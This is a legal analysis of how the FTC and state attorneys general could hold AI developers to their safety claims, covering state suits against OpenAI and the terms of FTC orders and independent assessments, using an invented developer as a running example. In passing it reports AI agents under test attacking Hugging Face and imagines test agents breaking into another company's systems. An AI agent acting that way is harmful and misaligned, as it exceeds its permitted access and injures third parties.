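Slaughter challenged her removal in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Under the FTC Act, a president may remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. Trump gave none of those reasons. In September 2025 the Court let the removal stand while it considered the case. At a Senate hearing before the ruling, Ted Cruz predicted the Court would side with Trump, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said the firings had "eviscerated" the agency's independence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence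 from Trump at Hearing*. The Commission still had no Democratic members in July 2026.

The FTC reviewed the Rytr order because the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review, and it wrote the policy statement because an executive order required one. A developer's chance of facing charges may therefore depend partly on what the president wants from AI companies at the time.

Ferguson also has a role in the president's AI policy. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Ferguson would lead it with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump’s AI task force to meet Thursday, FTC spokesperson says* (Rozen, 2026) and *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (Associated Press, 2026) instead name Clayton as the leader, which fits Ferguson's title of vice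 chair. The group adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), the day after the FTC sent its civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ferguson is therefore helping to oversee voluntary safety promises by two companies that his agency is investigating. He should know exactly what they agreed to do, which would help the FTC if one of them broke a promise. But the administration has presented the accord as an achievement and might not want to announce that a signatory had ignored it. The companies might also cooperate more with the task force because they fear the investigation, which would make it harder to tell how voluntary their promises are.

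Ferguson has generally been wary of regulating AI in advance. He said the FTC shouldn't "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (MLex, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). He told lawmakers that the agency would wait for problems before acting, but in the same testimony he defended cases against companies that had misrepresented how they collect and use data (The Record, *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*).

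Ferguson's emphasis changed after the attack on Hugging Face. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he argued that existing consumer protection and product liability law should come before any new statute. He also rejected companies blaming their AI agents. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, sees this as a shift from the Rytr dissent, in which Ferguson warned against penalizing a developer for what other people might do with its product. The two positions are compatible, though, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

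Zweifel-Keegan, a columnist, also writes that the FTC can enforce the commitments the companies made at the White House. Ferguson doesn't seem to have said the same about the accord. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree to limit AI development.

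On this record, the current commissioners would be most likely to charge a developer if an incident disproved a specific claim it had made to customers. For example, if a developer's sales page promised that its test agents could not reach the internet, and those agents then broke into another company's systems, the FTC would have both a false statement and a tangible injury. The commissioners would be less interested in Larkfield's late tests, especially if the August model turned out to be harmless.

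## State lawsuits that test the same argument

At least ten states have sued OpenAI since June 2026, largely over what it told people about ChatGPT's safety. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the states are using their own consumer-protection laws, which often apply a very similar test. If a judge decides one of these cases before the FTC brings its own, the ruling could show how courts will treat an AI developer's safety claims.

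### How state law follows Section 5

Every state has a law against deceptive business practices. Lawyers often call these laws "little FTC Acts" because many of them copy the phrase "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" from Section 5. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act requires courts to give "great weight" to FTC and federal court interpretations of Section 5. Idaho has a similar rule, and Arizona lets its courts use those interpretations as a guide. A judge in any of these states could therefore apply the FTC's 1983 test for deception, or the *Firestone* ruling on "The Safe Tire", to a claim about a chatbot.

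A developer can use the same rule in its defense. OpenAI could cite the FTC's reasons for canceling the Rytr order, especially its view that a tool with honest uses isn't unlawful just because some customers might misuse it. That might help against a claim that ChatGPT assisted people who were planning violence, but it might not help much against the states' main charge.

Some states follow the federal test less closely. Arkansas, for example, bans a list of specific practices, including *knowingly* making a false representation about a product. The FTC doesn't have to show that a company knew its claim was false, so a state with this requirement could lose a case that the FTC would win.

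### Where state law is easier to use

State suits differ from FTC suits most in the money they can seek. A first violation of Section 5 generally carries no fine, but many states can seek penalties in their first case against a company. Florida's maximum is $10,000 per violation, as PPC Land reported, although the state must show that the company knew or should have known its conduct was unlawful. If Florida sued Larkfield over its late tests, the company's test logs would be good evidence on that point. States can also usually seek refunds for customers without first winning a separate order.

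A state attorney general can file a case without a commission vote and may be able to try it before a jury. New Mexico did both in its case against Meta. According to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a jury there imposed $375 million in civil penalties because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. Platformer calls the case the template for the suits against OpenAI.

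The New Mexico verdict suggests that jurors will treat general assurances about safety as factual claims, at least when children are involved. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat promises to test models for dangerous capabilities, since few parents have heard of those promises.

### Florida's suit

Kentucky brought the first state case against an AI chatbot, suing Character Technologies earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Sam Altman personally.

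The Florida Attorney General's Office begins its complaint with a screenshot of the line "Built with safety in mind" from ChatGPT's page on parental controls, and responds, "Not so." It alleges that ChatGPT has aided killers, encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide and collected data from children without parental oversight, and that OpenAI knew the chatbot was dangerous. In its announcement of the suit, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the office also accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings.

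"Built with safety in mind" would be a weak basis for a deception charge on its own. It resembles "We build for safety at every step", the line from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that is probably puffery when read by itself. OpenAI can say that its engineers did have safety in mind, whatever the results. But "Built with safety in mind" appears on a page for parents deciding whether to let a child use the product, and they may reasonably take it to mean that the controls work. Florida's case on this point would then depend on evidence about the controls, such as how easily a teenager can get around them.

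OpenAI answered that it had built protections for minors into its products. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* quotes a spokesperson, Kayla Wood, who pointed to a tool that predicts users' ages, a more protective default when the company isn't confident of someone's age, and monitoring tools for parents. These specific claims about how the product works help OpenAI if they are accurate, but they also give the state more statements to check.

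Florida wants penalties, restitution and changes to OpenAI's conduct. Its requests include an order that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

The case was in federal court for part of the summer before a federal judge sent it back to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

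On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that the state wanted to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. Attorney General James Uthmeier argued that OpenAI had admitted it couldn't regulate its own technology, according to *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026).

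The court does not appear to have ruled on that request. Judges considering a temporary injunction normally ask whether the party requesting it is likely to win, so the judge might have to address, long before trial, whether OpenAI's safety claims were deceptive.

### The eight suits of 14 October 2026

The other states had been pressuring OpenAI for months. In June, a coalition of attorneys general requested information on a wide range of topics, and OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Platformer puts the coalition at 42 states, led by New York. In August, Iowa led 15 states in demanding answers about the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

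Then, on 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. All of their attorneys general are Republicans except Arizona's. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which the states had coordinated through shared lawyers. The eight suits are therefore less independent than they look, and eight judges may have to decide nearly the same questions and could disagree. Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman in October, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

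The main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. The table combines the statements that Bernard and Hendrix describe with the one at the start of Florida's complaint.

| What OpenAI told the public | Why the states call it misleading | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's parental controls are "Built with safety in mind" (Florida) | The safeguards, including the parental controls, are inadequate | Product marketing |
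| ChatGPT is safe, including for teenagers | It has encouraged self-harm, violence and delusions, and OpenAI knew of the risks | Product marketing |
| ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" | It has given dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice | Product marketing |
| The app suits users aged 12 or 13 and over | Children are exposed to harm, and some guardrails are easy to get around | Age rating |
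| OpenAI would devote more of its computing power to safety research | It did not do so | Safety commitment |
| OpenAI is a nonprofit | It has largely abandoned that status | Description of the company |

Three of these six statements are product marketing, and none comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That was probably a sensible choice, because parents see an age rating or a page about parental controls before they let a child use an app. The states can easily explain why those claims mattered, but they would have more trouble explaining why a parent relied on OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks.

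The pledge about computing power is the exception, and it is the closest any of these suits comes to a case about a broken safety commitment. The states are probably referring to OpenAI's July 2023 announcement that, over the next four years, it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for that work in May 2024.

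The 20% figure makes the promise much easier to test than a phrase like "safety is our priority", and OpenAI's internal records should show how much computing power the work received. But the four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that the promise isn't due yet. It could also count other safety research toward the total. The states would still have to show that the promise was likely to affect people's decisions about ChatGPT. They seem to cite it mainly as part of a misleading overall impression of safety, so they don't have to prove that customers cared about this promise in particular.

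Other parts of the suits depend less on what OpenAI said. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and imitate human emotion to keep them engaged, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Nebraska's suit relies on a law about the design of online services for children and two general consumer-protection statutes, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

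The complaints also cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence that OpenAI's agents can act dangerously, and Iowa's includes a separate count over how OpenAI tests such agents. The attack fits poorly with a claim that ChatGPT was falsely advertised as safe, because most of the agents' misbehavior happened in tests that did not involve ordinary users. It fits better with an argument that the tests were unfair to the people and organizations they put at risk.

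### What the states want, and how OpenAI replied

Arkansas is seeking some of the most ambitious remedies. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reported that the state wants $10,000 for each violation and twice that when the person harmed was elderly or disabled. Arkansas is also seeking damages and refunds for users.

The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. It might be trivial for OpenAI if each misleading page counted as one violation, but the basic penalty could reach $1 billion if the court counted a violation for each of 100,000 Arkansas users who saw a false claim.

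Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. The state asks for a ban on models that can improve themselves until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values.

These requests are hard to connect to the deception the state alleges. If OpenAI falsely told Arkansans that ChatGPT was safe, a court could order it to stop making the claim or to fix the product. Stopping tests of unreleased models would not correct anything OpenAI said about ChatGPT. Arkansas would do better to argue that the tests are likely to injure people in the state, but it would need evidence of that. OpenAI would also presumably object to a county court in Arkansas deciding which models it may test in California.

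OpenAI has defended its protections for young users. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails and parental controls. The company told reporters that "no system can be perfect" and that it would keep adding safeguards. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, also reports OpenAI's figures that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that they spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

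This reply defends the product's present condition better than it defends OpenAI's past statements. A safeguard introduced in August 2026 can't make a claim from 2024 true. The usage figures don't rebut the charge either, because a chatbot could be useful to most teenagers and still be dangerous for a few. In *Firestone*, an absolute safety claim was deceptive even though most of the tires were presumably fine.

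OpenAI may have better evidence in the public statements that it and its executives have made about risk. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that when the suits were announced, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, criticized Altman for telling Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Jurors may well dislike that remark, but OpenAI could use it to show that it never promised perfect safety. However, an interview in October 2026 would not have informed a parent who read only the app's age rating.

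### Texas and Pieces Technologies

An earlier state case about an AI company's claims ended without a lawsuit. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a tool that drafts summaries of patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same figure.

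The Texas attorney general concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have violated the state's consumer-protection law. In September 2024 he announced a settlement called an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company makes specific promises and the state closes its investigation. Pieces agreed to explain clearly what its accuracy figures meant or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

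Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its figures were accurate. According to Healthcare Dive, it also pointed out that the agreement was not a financial settlement. The assurance lasts five years, but the company told the HIPAA Journal that the state could rescind it after one year on request.

The case is a useful comparison for developers that publish test results. A rate of 1 in 100,000 sounds precise, but a hospital can't evaluate it without knowing what counts as a severe error and how the company looked for errors. Similarly, readers can't evaluate a developer's claim that its model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests without knowing what counts as dangerous and how the developer tested the model. Larkfield's hospital had the same problem when it bought a tool for summarizing patients' records partly because of a claim it couldn't check.

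The settlement is a limited precedent, though, because no judge decided whether the figures were deceptive. The figures also described how well a product worked, which is the usual subject of AI advertising cases, not how the developer promised to act.

### What the courts have decided so far

No court hearing the state suits against OpenAI appears to have ruled on puffery, materiality or free speech. The October cases are weeks old, and the one reported ruling in Florida's case was about which court should hear it.

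The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* reports that courts in other chatbot cases have rejected defenses based on Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a private suit over a teenager's death, that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was protected speech.

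Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers. Winning that argument wouldn't protect a false description of OpenAI's safety tests. A ruling that the First Amendment protects OpenAI's statements *about* ChatGPT would be much more damaging to the FTC, but such a ruling seems unlikely for an age rating or a product page.

A ruling on puffery would matter more. If a judge decides that "Built with safety in mind" is too vague to mislead parents, the FTC would have good reason to base its cases on statements with dates, numbers or words like "every" rather than on general safety language. If the judge allows the claim to go to trial, the FTC could be more confident about charging a company over the overall impression its marketing creates.

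The state lawsuits may establish less about materiality. A ruling that parents care whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would confirm what the FTC can already presume about health and safety claims. It wouldn't settle whether customers care if a developer finishes its bioweapons tests before launch. The pledge on computing power raises a question closer to that one, but a court could decide the whole case without answering it.

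A state ruling would not bind the FTC or a federal court interpreting Section 5. The evidence from a state case might be more useful than the ruling. If OpenAI's internal messages about its safety claims become public at a trial in Iowa or Florida, FTC staff could read them without sending another civil investigative demand.

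## What an FTC order could require, including independent assessments

The main dispute in a deception case against an AI developer would be over what the developer has to do afterwards. The FTC can get an order from its own commissioners or from a federal judge. The choice affects how much money the agency can recover and what happens if the developer later breaks the order.

### An administrative order or a court injunction

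Most companies settle before the commissioners have to decide the case. GoDaddy, a web hosting company, settled charges about its security claims in 2025 by signing the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*. In it, GoDaddy agreed that the FTC's complaint could be used to interpret the order. The same term would matter to an AI developer, because a word like "testing" in its order could be interpreted using a complaint whose allegations the developer never admitted.

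The administrative route is slow if the company contests the charges. The FTC charged LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, in August 2013. The commissioners ruled against the company in July 2016, and an appeals court threw out their order in 2018. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

The FTC can instead ask a federal district judge for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. A judge can act within days in an emergency, as several did in Operation AI Comply. But Section 13(b) covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2019, the Third Circuit appeals court refused to let the FTC use it against conduct that had ended years earlier. If Larkfield, the invented developer, had deleted its promise and stopped releasing untested models, the FTC would probably have to bring an administrative case.

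For decades the FTC also used Section 13(b) to get money back for consumers. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes it as the agency's main way of doing so for first-time violations. A district court had ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies made deceptive payday loans, to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed and ended this use of Section 13(b), because an injunction concerns future conduct and Congress had provided for refunds elsewhere in the Act.

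| | Administrative order | Injunction under Section 13(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The commissioners | A federal district judge |
| Money for customers | Only through a second lawsuit, under Section 19 | None |
| If the company breaks it | A civil penalty for each violation | Sanctions for contempt of court |

In a Section 19 lawsuit, a court can order refunds or damages and cancel contracts. The FTC must meet the dishonesty condition described earlier and generally has to start its case within three years of the conduct. Larkfield's test logs might be enough to prove dishonesty. Calculating refunds or damages would be harder, since nobody knows how much of a monthly chatbot subscription paid for a test that ended 17 days late. Canceling the hospital's contract would be simpler.

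These limits apply to what the FTC can win, and a company can agree to more in a settlement. DoNotPay's $193,000 is an example.

### Why a first violation is usually free and a second is not

"Deceptive" is a broad term, and Congress mostly reserved fines for companies that had clearer notice of what they must not do. A final order gives that notice to the company it names. If the company breaks the order, it can owe up to $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations. Each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate violation, Mondaq notes.

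The figure dates from January 2025. Agencies normally raise their penalties for inflation every year, but there was no adjustment for 2026. The Federal Maritime Commission (2026), for example, announced in June that, following guidance from the White House budget office, it would keep using its 2025 amounts.

A first case can still bring penalties if the company broke a specific rule. The most relevant one for chatbots is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, and the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists it among the laws that carry penalties. The Act requires companies selling automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose all material terms before taking payment details. In a 2021 case against MoviePass, a cinema subscription service, the FTC read "material terms" to include facts about the service as well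 as the billing. The agency might argue that Larkfield should have told subscribers the August model was untested, though that would extend the theory well beyond the MoviePass case.

If Larkfield settled, no other developer would face fines for knowingly doing the same thing, because those fines require a litigated order and a settlement doesn't count as one.

### How far an order can reach beyond the false claim

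The simplest order bans the company from repeating its false statement, but the FTC usually writes the ban more broadly. The FTC alleged that Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools, promised to tell schools promptly about data breaches and then failed to do so. The FTC's *Decision and Order* in that case, issued in June 2026, bars the company from misrepresenting how quickly it will report a breach or how it protects personal data in general. GoDaddy's order covers claims about taking part in any security program run by a government or an industry body. A similar clause for an AI developer could cover claims about complying with the White House accord.

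Lawyers call this broader coverage "fencing in". The Supreme Court set the limit on it in *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), a case about coats sold under the name "Alpacuna" that contained no vicuña wool. Courts will interfere with the FTC's choice of remedy only if the remedy has "no reasonable relation to the unlawful practices". But the Court sent the case back so the FTC could consider whether a few explanatory words on the label would be enough, instead of a ban on the name. A developer would cite that part of the ruling, since a disclosure costs much less than a testing program.

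In deciding how broad an order can be, courts generally look at how serious and deliberate the violation was, whether the company has a record of violations, and how easily it could use the same deception to sell other products. Sears falsely advertised that people didn't need to rinse dishes before putting them in its dishwasher. In 1982 a federal appeals court upheld an order covering Sears's claims about all its major home appliances. By the same reasoning, an order over Larkfield's August launch could cover claims about every model it sells.

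To help the FTC check on it, Illuminate must also file a sworn compliance report after a year, certify its compliance annually, and report any data breach to the FTC within 14 days of notifying another government body. For ten years it must create records, including security complaints and copies of its widely distributed advertisements, and it must keep each one for five years. FTC staff may pose as customers to see whether the company is obeying the order.

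The most demanding part of an order is usually a mandated program. Illuminate must run a written security program with a named employee in charge, annual reports to the board, vulnerability scans every four months and a penetration test at least once a year. The FTC can also adapt a program to an unusual technology. Hackers took more than $100 million in digital assets from a system that Illusory Systems ran for moving them between blockchains. According to Inside Privacy, the company's proposed order would require "a way to quickly pause or limit the functioning of" any system that can take irreversible actions, if it behaves unexpectedly. With few changes, that clause could apply to AI agents.

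Some orders have required checks before a product reaches customers. Facebook's 2020 order requires a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch, and Zoom's 2021 order requires staff to review software updates for security flaws. These clauses are the best models for an order about dangerous-capability tests.

An order to delete a model would be more drastic. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, the photo app described earlier, delete facial-recognition models it had built with its users' pictures. The agency reasoned that the company shouldn't keep what it had gained from the deception. Larkfield didn't build its August model from late tests, so ordering it to delete the model would have little to do with the violation.

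It is less certain whether a court would impose a testing program on an unwilling developer. The developer could argue that deleting the promise would end any deception, and that the FTC has no basis for ordering tests the company no longer claims to run. The FTC could answer that customers would go on believing the old claim and that the company has shown it can't keep track of its own tests. Courts have rarely had to decide the question, because companies that receive such programs nearly always agree to them.

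### What *LabMD* ruled out

The main obstacle to a mandated program comes from the case against LabMD, which refused to settle. The billing manager's computer had LimeWire, a music-sharing application, on it against company policy. For most of a year, LimeWire exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal information of 9,300 people. The FTC found LabMD's security unfair and ordered the company to set up a program "reasonably designed" to protect personal data.

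In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit assumed that LabMD had broken the law but vacated the FTC's order because it was unenforceable. Judge Tjoflat, writing for the court, imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD's data-security program lacked some feature, *x*. The FTC's expert would testify that any reasonable program includes *x*, LabMD's expert would disagree, and the judge would have no basis in the order for deciding who was right. If the judge sided with the FTC anyway, the agency could come back for *y* and then *z*, until the court was in effect running the business.

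The same thing would happen to an order requiring "reasonable safety testing" of AI models, and probably sooner, because experts disagree more about AI tests than about passwords. An order that said "finish the tests on this list, on the version you will sell, before you sell it" would fare much better because a judge could check compliance against a log.

*LabMD* has limited reach because it concerned an unfairness charge in a contested case and binds only federal courts in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can usually appeal an FTC order anywhere it does business, so a large developer could probably choose that circuit. The court also accepted that a narrower order, such as one to prevent employees from installing unauthorized programs, might have been enforceable. The FTC seems to have had this ruling in mind when it wrote Illuminate's order,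 which sets a scanning schedule and lists required safeguards.

### The independent-assessment clause, term by term

An assessment clause requires the company to hire an outsider to check the program that the rest of the order requires. The order against LabMD included a typical older version of the clause. It was in effect only briefly because the courts suspended and then vacated the order. The clause in the Illuminate order sets much stricter requirements for evidence.

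| Term | LabMD, 2016 | Illuminate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor | The company | The company proposes one and an FTC official approves or refuses |
| Qualifications | One of several named security certificates, or similar skills and FTC approval | "Qualified, objective, independent", with no list of certificates |
| What the assessor decides | Whether the program gives "reasonable assurance" that data is protected | Whether the company runs the program, how well it works, and where its gaps are |
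| Evidence | Whatever the profession generally accepts | The same, but mainly independent evidence, which the assessor must identify and justify |
| Frequency | After the first 180 days, then every two years | The same |
| Duration | 20 years | 10 years |
| Who sees the report | The FTC gets the first one, and later ones if it asks | The same, but the company must also prepare redacted copies of the later ones |

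Illuminate sends the FTC the name and qualifications of its proposed assessor, and an FTC official makes the final decision. The company still hires the assessor, so an assessor who wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient. For AI, there would also be few candidates. Some of the most experienced evaluators have worked with the developers for years, and METR, one of the best known, is part of the FTC's current inquiry.

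The assessor judges the company against the program in the order, using "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession". Security auditors have such standards, but AI evaluators have them only for some tasks, such as keeping proper records of a test. They have none for deciding whether a test would have caught a dangerous capability. An assessor could therefore be more confident that Larkfield ran its tests on time than that the tests were good.

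Illuminate's assessor can't rely mainly on what managers say. The report must identify the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind each finding, explain why they were enough, and state how many hours each team member worked. It must also follow up on weaknesses from the previous report. The company must give the assessor everything relevant that isn't privileged, and misleading the assessor about any material fact would be a separate violation of the order.

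The assessor keeps its working papers for five years and must give them to the FTC within ten days of a written request. It can't refuse on the grounds of trade secrets or legal privilege. AI developers would probably fight this term hardest, because the papers might describe how to get past a model's safeguards. Customers and the public don't automatically see any of this material, so a hospital that bought Larkfield's model would know an assessor existed but not what the assessor had found.

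Two years is a long time between assessments of an AI developer. Larkfield released four models in one year. At that pace, an assessor reviewing the previous two years might be looking at eight launches, most of them for models the company no longer sold. The FTC could ask for shorter periods or for a check at each major release.

According to Corporate Compliance Insights, independent assessments are widely regarded as the largest cost of an FTC order, since each one also takes months of preparation and follow-up. For a frontier developer, the money would be trivial next to the cost of training, but a delayed launch would be a significant burden.

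Illuminate may also reuse an assessment it obtains for another regulator, if that assessment meets the order's requirements. A similar provision could reduce the burden on an AI developer that a future statute requires to be audited. The audits that companies promised at the White House are less certain to qualify, because the promise is voluntary and the auditors' reports go to the company's own board.

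### Orders with an assessor

| Order | What the company had told people | Money | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2011 | It would use Gmail users' information only to provide email | None | Privacy, every two years for 20 years |
| Facebook, 2012 | Users could limit who saw their information, and it had checked the security of "Verified Apps" | None | Privacy, every two years for 20 years |
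| Facebook, 2020 | Privacy claims that broke the 2012 order | $5 billion penalty | Privacy, every two years for 20 years |
| Zoom, 2021 | Its meetings had end-to-end encryption | None | Security, every two years for 20 years |
| Twitter, 2022 | It collected phone numbers to secure accounts, when it also used them for advertising | $150 million penalty for breaking a 2011 order | Privacy and security, every two years for 20 years |
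| GoDaddy, 2025 | Its hosting was secure | None | Security, every two years for 20 years |
| Aylo, 2025 | It "strictly prohibited" videos of child abuse | $5 million to Utah | Content safety, every two years for 10 years, plus privacy and security |
| Illuminate, 2026 | It protected students' data and would report breaches promptly | None | Security, every two years for 10 years |

The FTC can require independent assessments without charging unfairness. It did so in its Google order, which rested on deception charges alone and was the agency's first settlement to require a comprehensive privacy program. GoDaddy's case is more typical in combining the two kinds of charges. The FTC's *GoDaddy Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2025) lists one unfairness count over poor security and two deception counts over the company's claims about that security. GoDaddy told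 PYMNTS that it expected "minimal financial impact" from complying.

One of the claims in the first Facebook case closely resembles a safety commitment. Facebook gave some apps a "Verified" badge and told users this meant it had reviewed their security. According to the FTC, Facebook had done no more to check those apps than any others. Larkfield made the same sort of claim about models.

The most useful precedent for AI may be the case against Aylo, which runs Pornhub. The FTC and Utah alleged that Aylo claimed to prohibit videos and photos showing child sexual abuse or people who hadn't consented, but did little to block tens of thousands of them. According to Perkins Coie, the settlement requires Aylo to run a program to keep such material off its sites and to have an independent third party assess that program. Deseret News (2025) reported that Aylo would owe $10 million if it broke the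 order. The FTC thus applied an assessor clause from data protection orders to a company's safety practices. The precedent may not fully carry over to AI, because the harm to victims was severe and well documented, and the case included an unfairness charge.

### Orders without one

The FTC's settlements over exaggerated AI products generally don't require independent assessments. DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado all settled without such a requirement. IntelliVision must test properly before it makes new claims, but nobody outside the company regularly checks the testing. Air AI's owners accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and an $18 million judgment, but they will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest, CFO Dive reported.

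Rite Aid's 2023 settlement is a partial exception. The case was about an AI facial recognition system that led to false accusations against shoppers, but the settlement required outside assessments only of the company's data security, which security auditors already knew how to audit. For any facial recognition Rite Aid might use after its five-year ban, the settlement relied mainly on the company's own testing.

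The FTC doesn't always require an independent assessor when a company breaks a promise. Nomi, which failed to offer the in-store opt-out it had promised, only had to stop misrepresenting people's choices. Everalbum had to delete data and models, and the companies that falsely claimed to belong to Safe Harbor had to stop making that claim.

### What predicts the clause

The seriousness of a product's purpose doesn't explain which FTC orders require an independent assessor. Zoom's order, over the encryption of video calls, required one, but Evolv's did not, even though Evolv sold scanners meant to keep weapons out of schools.

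A better predictor of independent assessments is whether the false claim is about something the company has to keep doing where customers can't see it. When a company exaggerates a product's accuracy, the FTC can tell it to stop, and anyone can test the next version. But customers can't check how a company protects their data, and the risk continues after the company withdraws a false claim about it. A false claim about safety testing is similar in this respect to the claims in the Google and GoDaddy cases.

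The other predictors are less favorable to the FTC. Nearly all the orders with assessors involve personal data, a field with an established auditing profession. Most also followed a breach, large-scale misuse of data, some other identifiable harm, or a violation of an earlier order. Nomi and Everalbum were small companies with no comparable incident. A developer of any size that finished a harmless test late would look more like Nomi, while one whose model broke into other companies' systems would look more like GoDaddy.

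### Would the present Commission want it?

The commissioners canceled the FTC's order against Rytr, citing AI innovation, and Parker Poe (2025) concluded that AI businesses could expect "a relatively longer leash" where harm is indirect or speculative. Giving an outside assessor access to a developer's test records would impose some burden, so this Commission might avoid requiring it.

The Commission has nevertheless continued to require assessments. In May 2025 it voted 3–0 to finalize GoDaddy's order, which was negotiated under the previous leadership. It then obtained new assessment clauses against Aylo, Illuminate and Illusory. It also refused to cancel its order against SpyFone, a phone-surveillance app, whose founder must get assessments of any business of his that collects personal data, according to the FTC. But the Commission has shortened its orders. Both security orders it announced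 in December 2025 last ten years, whereas longstanding FTC policy was twenty, Inside Privacy notes.

The shorter term isn't universal. PPC Land reported that in 2026 Cox Media Group accepted 20 years of oversight for selling small businesses a nonexistent AI product that supposedly listened to people's conversations through their phones. According to DLA Piper (2026), the complaints in that case used the "means and instrumentalities" charge for the first time since the Rytr reversal, against firms that had supplied deceptive marketing material. The Commission seems less concerned about long orders than about weak legal theories.

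The FTC also seems willing to fight companies that won't settle. *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026) gives current lawsuits against Ticketmaster, Uber and LA Fitness as examples, and cites a January 2026 request to hold payment processors in contempt for violating a 2015 order.

The White House accord makes it easier to defend an order requiring an independent assessor. OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to hire outside auditors, so they could hardly argue that an outside audit itself would cripple innovation. They could still object to the FTC's powers to veto the assessor and see the working papers, the powers that would make the audit more than voluntary.

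### How likely an assessor is

Suppose the FTC obtains a deception order against a leading developer over a safety commitment. My rough estimate would be a poor thing to lean on without the facts of the case, because the facts matter so much:

| What the case is about | Chance that the order includes an outside assessor |
|---|---|
| A late or skipped test, with no injury | About 35% |
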